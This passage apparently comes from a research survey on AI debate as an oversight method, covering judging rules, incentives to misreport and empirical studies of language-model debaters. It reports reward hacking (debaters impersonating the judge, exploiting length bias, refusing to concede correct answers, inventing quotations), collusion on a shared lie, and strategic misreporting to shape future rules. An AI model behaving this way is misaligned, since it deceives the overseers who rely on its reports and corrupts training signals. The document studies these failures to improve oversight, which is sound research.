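The proof also considers each debate separately. Suppose the judge reviews its rule after every hundred debates and switches to "always A" if the debaters have agreed on B suspiciously often. A debater that wants B in future debates may now gain by saying A in this one, because its report affects the later rule as well as the current verdict. Strategy-proofness in a single debate does not rule out this incentive. The judge can remove it by fixing the rule for the whole series, or by basing any revision on information that the debaters' reports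 cannot affect.

A system can come to behave strategically without foresight. Bergemann and colleagues distinguish an agent that understands how its reports affect its later treatment from one shaped by selection. If training corrects only the detected misreports, the undetected ones persist, whether or not the system understands the situation.

Debaters may not learn to oppose each other well even when the reward is exactly what the designer intended. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must discover the judge's standards by trial and error. In each round, a Proposer answers a question and argues for the answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge says who won. The debaters never see the correct answer. The paper counts a mistake whenever the Proposer's answer is wrong.

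One example repeats a single question with two possible answers. The Proposer also has two possible opening arguments. After the strong opening, the judge gives the correct verdict whatever the Responder says, but after the weak one, the verdict depends on the Responder's reply. The Proposer doesn't know which opening is strong, so it picks an answer and an opening at random, keeps them until it loses, and then tries another combination.

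The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak opening. If the Responder then makes the reply that lets the answer stand, the Proposer wins, so it changes nothing and keeps giving the wrong answer. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least a quarter of the number of rounds, however long training lasts.

The Responder can let a wrong answer through even though its rewards are the exact opposite of the Proposer's. This is because Lechner and colleagues assume that each debater minimises its worst-case losses. In the Responder's worst case, the Proposer has the right answer and the strong opening every time, so the Responder loses whatever it does. By that standard all its strategies are equally good, including the useless one. Lechner and colleagues propose judging the Responder by its regret instead, which counts only losses in rounds it could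 have won. A Responder that minimises regret always attacks, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5.

In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, but this bound can be weak. In another example, debaters with the lowest possible worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the answers make at most one mistake. The example mixes one easy question with many others for which the Proposer has to guess a winning argument that it cannot learn. In the worst case, the Proposer loses half its debates. Getting the easy question wrong half the time would be no worse, so a worst-case standard allows it. A Proposer that tried to do well on every kind of question would have a reason to learn the easy one.

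Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperative debaters may be a promising direction. But their cooperative debaters both aim to make as few mistakes as possible, and a trainer who could be sure of instilling that goal would have much less need of a debate.

Mistakes by the judge also do more damage during learning because debaters see only verdicts, not the correct answers. When a learner sees the correct answers, its number of mistakes grows roughly in step with the number of answers recorded wrongly. Suppose that cooperative debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, and that the judge gets k rounds wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some kinds of question, any way of learning makes a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, so each wrong verdict does more damage when the judge's standard is harder to learn. They also give a method that makes at most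 16 × k × d mistakes on average.

### Rewards for agents with unknown preferences

A designer who can't see what an agent wants can ask, and reward the agent according to its answer. Bergemann and colleagues study when this works. The agent first reports its type, meaning its preferences, its beliefs, and what it knows and can do. It then receives an instruction and acts. The reward has to deter the agent from lying, from disobeying, and from lying first and then disobeying.

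Abilities are easier to ask about than preferences, because an agent can pose as a less able one but not as a more able one. This kind of pretence is transitive, so the revelation principle holds and a designer need only consider rewards that make agents honest and obedient.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on whether abler agents are more or less biased. In one of their models, the designer decides how wide a range of actions to permit. If abler agents are less biased, the designer can give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability. The designer then does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If abler agents are more biased, the designer would like to restrict them more tightly, so they would pose as less able. Asking then doesn't help, and the best policy is to permit everyone the same set of actions.

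With two agents, the designer can also compare their reports. In another example, each agent privately knows whether it is high or low, and there are two equally likely states. In state 1, both agents are high. In state 0, one is high and the other is low, and each agent is equally likely to be the low one. A high agent therefore thinks the other is high with probability 2/3, while a low agent is certain the other is high.

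The designer treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what the other agent in fact reported, minus the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities:

| | The other reports high | The other reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Agent reports low** | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, a high agent expects a score of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. A low agent expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases, and the designer can multiply the scores until this margin outweighs anything the agent might gain by lying. The designer then adds a reward that cancels the agent's own preferences among the actions the designer wants, and forbids all others.

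Bergemann and colleagues prove that this approach can produce any feasible behaviour if agents of different types always have different beliefs about each other. The designer must also know which beliefs go with which type, and the rewards must cost nothing and have no upper limit.

In the running example, both debaters know the answer and know that the other does too, so the score is 1 if their reports match and −1 if they don't. If the designer multiplies the score by at least a half, a debater that values its favoured verdict at 1 does best to be honest when its opponent is honest. But two debaters that always say A also score 1, so a shared lie is an equilibrium too, as it was under the threat of a void debate. Bergemann and colleagues require only that the intended outcome be one of the equilibria, and leave preventing collusion to future work.

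The score also would not reveal what a debater wants, because two versions of debater 1 that favour different verdicts but have the same expectations about debater 2 would make the same forecast.

A designer can sometimes correct for biases by making each agent's reward depend on the other's action. Suppose two agents each have to state a number, and the true value is 10. Agent 1 would like its own answer to be 4 too high, and agent 2 would like its own to be 1 too low. Each loses the square of the distance from the answer it would like. The designer doesn't know the true value or the biases, but it knows that agent 2's bias is always a quarter of agent 1's and in the opposite direction. It can fine the agents in proportion to the square of the gap between their answers:

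| Fine per unit of squared gap | Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 9 |
| 4.5 for each agent | 11.75 | 11.25 |
| 7.5 for agent 1, 1.5 for agent 2 | 10.25 | 9.75 |

Equal fines bring the agents' answers together around the wrong number because their biases don't cancel out. The unequal fines follow Bergemann and colleagues' formula, which uses the known relation between the biases. Larger fines from the same formula bring both answers as close to 10 as the designer likes, and these answers are the only equilibrium.

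The method works because the gap between the answers reveals both biases. If the biases could vary independently, many pairs of biases would produce the same gap, and Bergemann and colleagues leave open what the designer should do in that case. In a debate over A and B, the two reports reveal even less, because they can only match or differ.

### How much a designer needs to know about preferences

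A design that is impossible when the mediator knows nothing about the parties' preferences may become possible at some point before the mediator knows everything. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, looks for that point in disputes where the parties can pay each other, such as two neighbouring landowners choosing where to draw a boundary. If the mediator knows nothing, no rule can simultaneously make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the settlement with the largest combined gain, leave neither owner worse off, and do without outside money.

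Nakamura shows that a rough estimate of the combined gain is enough. For two owners, the mediator needs a figure r such that the largest possible combined gain, if there is any, lies between r/2 and r. The rule adopts the best settlement if its reported combined gain is at least r/2, and sets payments that leave each owner with the combined gain minus r/2. Each owner then does best by reporting honestly, because that makes the combined gain as large as possible.

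Suppose the best settlement is worth 110 to one owner and costs the other 30, for a combined gain of 80. The result depends on the mediator's figure:

| Mediator's figure r | Settlement | Each owner's final gain | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | 50 | 20 short |
| 80 | Yes | 40 | Balanced |
| 100 | Yes | 30 | 20 left over |
| 160 | Yes | 0 | 80 left over |
| 200 | No | 0 | None changes hands |

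Any figure from 80 to 160 meets all four requirements. If the payments must also balance exactly, the mediator needs the exact figure, 80. Nakamura proves that neither information requirement can be loosened to let the same figure cover more cases. For exact balance, the proof assumes at least three alternatives, including no settlement. With more parties, the estimate must be tighter. For ten parties and a figure of 100, the combined gain must be between 90 and 100.

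Honesty is a dominant strategy in every row of the table, including the first and last, where the mediator's figure is wrong. In those rows, as with the debaters who both want B, the mistake spoils the result but doesn't remove the incentive to be honest.

This kind of knowledge doesn't solve the judge's main problem, since even a judge who is certain of both rankings errs 30% of the time. Knowing how the debaters' preferences vary with the truth would help more, and a rough estimate may be enough for that too. With a concession rate of 20%, the judge can choose between "A unless both say B" and "always A" by knowing only whether c is above or below 13%.

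It can't safely get that estimate by asking the debaters. Two debaters that both want B would say they share no goal, because that answer keeps the rule that gives them B. The choice between the two rules would then depend on a report that the debaters benefit from falsifying, so the procedure as a whole would not be strategy-proof, even though each rule is.

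## Testing a judging rule on language-model debaters

A proof that a rule is strategy-proof depends on assumptions about what the debaters want and can do. A designer can measure whether a language model wins more often when it misreports, even though they can't check those assumptions by inspecting the model.

### An invented example

Suppose a judge reads both sides' statements and picks the more convincing one. Each debater can describe the strength of its evidence honestly or exaggerate it. These invented figures give debater 1's chance of winning in a state in which debater 1 is right:

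| Invented figures | Debater 2 is honest | Debater 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 is honest** | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **Debater 1 exaggerates** | 0.80 | 0.65 |

A debater's gain from switching is its chance of winning when it misreports minus its chance when it is honest, with its opponent's behaviour unchanged. Debater 1 gains 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 against an honest opponent and 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05 against one that exaggerates. Debater 2 wins whenever debater 1 loses, so it gains 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 against an honest opponent and 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 against one that exaggerates. Exaggerating is therefore a dominant strategy for both.

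If both debaters exaggerate, debater 1 wins 65% of the time. Debater 1 is right, so the judge is also right 65% of the time, compared with 75% if both debaters were honest.

Suppose the figures are the mirror image when debater 2 is right. The judge then errs 25% of the time with honest debaters and 35% of the time with debaters that play to win. In the running example, a judge who ignores the debaters and always chooses A errs 30% of the time. A designer who tested the rule only on honest debaters would adopt it, and would then get a higher error than by always choosing A when the debaters play to win.

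A weak penalty for exaggeration would lower the judge's accuracy. Suppose the penalty takes 0.10 of a win from an exaggerating debater on average, including cases the judge misses. Debater 1 gains only 0.05 from exaggerating, so it becomes honest. Debater 2 gains 0.15, so it keeps exaggerating, and the judge's accuracy falls to 60%. An average penalty above 0.15 would make both debaters honest and bring accuracy back to 75%. The designer therefore has to know each debater's gain separately.

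### The test procedure

1. Collect questions with known answers that the judge can't reliably answer alone, and record how often the judge is right without a debate. Such questions are hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes machine-generated labels that were often wrong, and other question sets that had become too easy for the models. Good results on questions with known answers may also fail to carry over to questions nobody can answer, which are the ones debate is for.

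2. Decide what counts as misreporting, such as inventing a quotation, overstating confidence or leaving out a damaging passage. Then run each question with both debaters honest, with each one misreporting alone, and with both misreporting. This covers only the kinds of misreporting that the designer thought of.

3. Compute the gain from switching for each debater, for each possible right answer, and for an honest and a misreporting opponent. That makes eight gains. One that is clearly above zero shows that honesty is not dominant. If none is, no misreport in the test paid, though another might.

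4. Swap the sides and the speaking order. If one model is simply the better arguer, it will win from both sides. A rule that is right 75% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 60% when it speaks first. Swapping exposes such a bias, but averaging over both orders doesn't remove it from any single debate.

5. Train the debaters further against the rule and repeat the test at several stages. Training can turn up misreports that no instruction would have produced. It can't show what still longer training would do.

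6. Repeat everything with other judges, including people. A gain that appears with only one judge probably comes from that judge's habits, while a gain that appears with all of them points to the rule. Judges can share a weakness, however, especially if they are similar models.

Small gains take many debates to detect. The designer needs about 1,100 debates with honest play and another 1,100 with misreporting to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.05, like debater 1's, at the usual 5% significance level. For a gain of 0.15, like debater 2's, about 150 of each are enough. These figures assume a different question for each debate. Using the same questions for both kinds of play usually reduces the number of debates needed.

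### Assigned and chosen sides in the early experiments

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters as stand-ins for capable AI systems in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The experimenters randomly assigned each debater one of two answers to defend. Debaters could reveal short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

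Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time in consultancy, where they heard only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage, and in 33% the judge had stopped the debate too early. Better debaters should miss less. But when GPT-4 replaced the debaters, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy.

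The scoring in this experiment did not make the debaters' preferences exactly opposed. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer. If the judge ended at 50%, both scored −1. If the judge ended at 90% for one side, the scores were −0.15 and −3.32. A debater equally likely to get either of those scores expected −1.74 on average, so both debaters would rather have left the judge undecided. Scoring each debater by the probability itself would remove this shared interest.

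*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) also assigned the sides and hid the text from the judge, but used language models as debaters. It found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that selecting more persuasive arguments helped further. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included questions for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those questions, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

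Kenton et al. also tried letting a debater choose its answer. Accuracy under this design can't be compared with accuracy when the experimenter assigns sides. If sides are assigned at random, a judge who always believes debater 1 is right half the time. If debater 1 chooses its own answer and knows the right one 90% of the time, the same judge is right 90% of the time without learning anything from the argument. Letting a debater choose therefore tests whether it can persuade the judge of what the debater already believes.

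These experiments used prompting or selection to make models argue well. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained the models instead, again on stories hidden from the judge, and measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other saved versions of the model. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the people involved, debate was the only method under which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debater became stronger. The team also trained a better calibrated judge, because in an earlier experiment an AI judge had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time.

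### Beliefs, chosen sides and the last word

A debater who defends a wrong answer may sincerely believe it. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues therefore measured the models' beliefs before the debates began. They put 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, to four models: o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model each question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

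They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief. A stable answer may be just a trained way of talking. The measure also doesn't directly show which verdict a model prefers, so a designer can't use it to confirm that two debaters' preferences are opposed.

Next, the experimenters described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's belief, and asked the model to choose a side to defend. All four models switched from their earlier answer much more often than when they were told nothing about the judge. The experimenters told the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective and did not show it the description. Because the prompt told the models to convince the judge, switching was a sensible way to try to win and does not necessarily show a separate tendency to please. Either way, two debaters given the same description may choose the same side and so prefer the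 same verdict. This could not happen in the sequential debates, because the experimenters gave the second debater the side the first had not chosen.

The second speaker had a large advantage when the debaters took turns. Each pair of models held 290 debates, with each model opening half of them. Without an advantage, the second speaker would win about 145, and would seldom win more than 162 by chance. In five of the six pairings, it won far more than 162. This doesn't count against opposed preferences, because debaters who want opposite verdicts both want the last word, but it shows that the verdict depended on something unrelated to the merits of either side. Having both debaters write each round's statements at the same time removes the advantage.

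As noted in the previous section, models won debates more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments were also somewhat more aggressive.

A model that held back when it argued against its belief would not really be opposed to its opponent, but the quality ratings make holding back a less likely explanation for the lost debates. The judge's own leanings may explain them better. Haiku judged debates on the same question between different pairs of models, and when the debaters wrote simultaneously, an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side (the minimum possible is 50%). If Haiku tends to share the debaters' beliefs, the side they believe in will win more often even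 if they argue equally well for both. The questions had no right answers, so nobody can say whether the verdicts were accurate.

### Debaters trained against the judge

The strongest evidence on trained debaters comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). The paper studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Models trained this way often learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

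In the experiment, Alice solves a hard mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, apart from penalties for breaking rules on format and length. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. The experimenters used the known answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

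| Source of Alice's reward | Her highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the last, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate how certain this gain is, because they count several attempts at the same problem as independent.

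The results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or an imaginary opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice did not develop these tricks, her accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer.

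Bob still learned to misreport. His prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded anything, and he learned to pick at ambiguities in the wording of the problem. A second prompt, which told him to make the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour. Bob earned more whenever Alice lost, even if she was right, and this reward overrode the instruction to be honest. Results from debaters prompted to be honest are therefore a poor guide to how trained debaters will behave.

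Bob also exploited the judge's bias toward long answers, and he won almost every debate in early runs without a word limit. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. When the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and cutting its responses to under 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations. Letting Alice reply to him made the weakened judge more reliable.

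One experiment is relevant to private preferences. The experimenters prompted Alice to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode this instruction too, and her accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as before. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer because it suggests that the reward can displace a goal that conflicts with it. But a prompted goal is easy to displace, and Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested goals that a model acquired in earlier training.

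They also paired versions of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. This is useful because two debaters who improve together can keep the same win rate. Both improved at first, then levelled off by about 40% of the way through training. There were no clear signs that the two were cycling through the same strategies, each beating the other's last one.

A designer who lacks the means to train models can instead generate many outputs and select the ones that do best with the judge, which is cheaper. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this with 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest made Alice's side win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a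 critic removed this effect. On formal mathematical proofs, however, adding a reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

Arcadia Alignment found no measurable benefit from also selecting the best criticisms. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report that, in preliminary runs, a critic who did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 problems, and selecting from a fixed pool puts much less pressure on the judge than training does. Over a long training run, Alice has time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Both results may therefore be right for the amount of optimisation each team used.

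Training can also fail to teach the debaters anything. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's sub-claims. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice hardly changed. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but their listed limitations include small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards, any of which could also explain the result. If the debaters don't learn, the experiment can't show whether the rule rewards misreporting.

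### The same debaters before different judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. The experimenters assigned the sides and required each debater to keep to a consistent line. They feared that without this requirement, models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and merely word it differently, even when assigned opposite sides.

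| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but about half of them began with a false belief about the topic, and their final accuracy was less than eight points above chance. A group of human judges who combined their verdicts in a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

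Results for the two AI judges moved in opposite directions, although the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite statistically significant. A designer who had tested only GPT-5.2 would have had a higher opinion of the rule than one who had tested only Claude. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A designer can use this to predict whether debate will help, by having both models mark the same set of answers before running any debates.

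### Symptoms of a failing rule

- One position or speaking order wins too often. If the designer assigns sides at random and uses both orders equally, each position should win about half the time. Where Alice chooses an answer and Bob attacks it, she should win about as often as she is right. If her answers are right 75% of the time but she wins only 30% of debates, the judge believes Bob too readily, as it did before Kenton and colleagues limited his words.

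- Transcripts stop affecting verdicts. The judge may follow its own opinion, as Haiku seems to have done, or believe whoever speaks to it, like the AI judge that nearly always sided with the consultant. To check for the first fault, the designer can compare the judge's verdicts with and without the transcript, on questions that it gets wrong when it answers alone. To check for the second, the designer can give the same speaker the opposite side and see whether the judge still agrees.

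- Accuracy falls as the debaters improve. The warning sign is a debater that wins more often against earlier versions of its opponent while the judge is right less often. Some checks for the first two symptoms, such as counting each position's wins when sides are assigned at random, work without known answers, but a designer can't measure accuracy without them. It is therefore worth setting aside some questions with known answers, keeping them out of training, and running them again at every stage.
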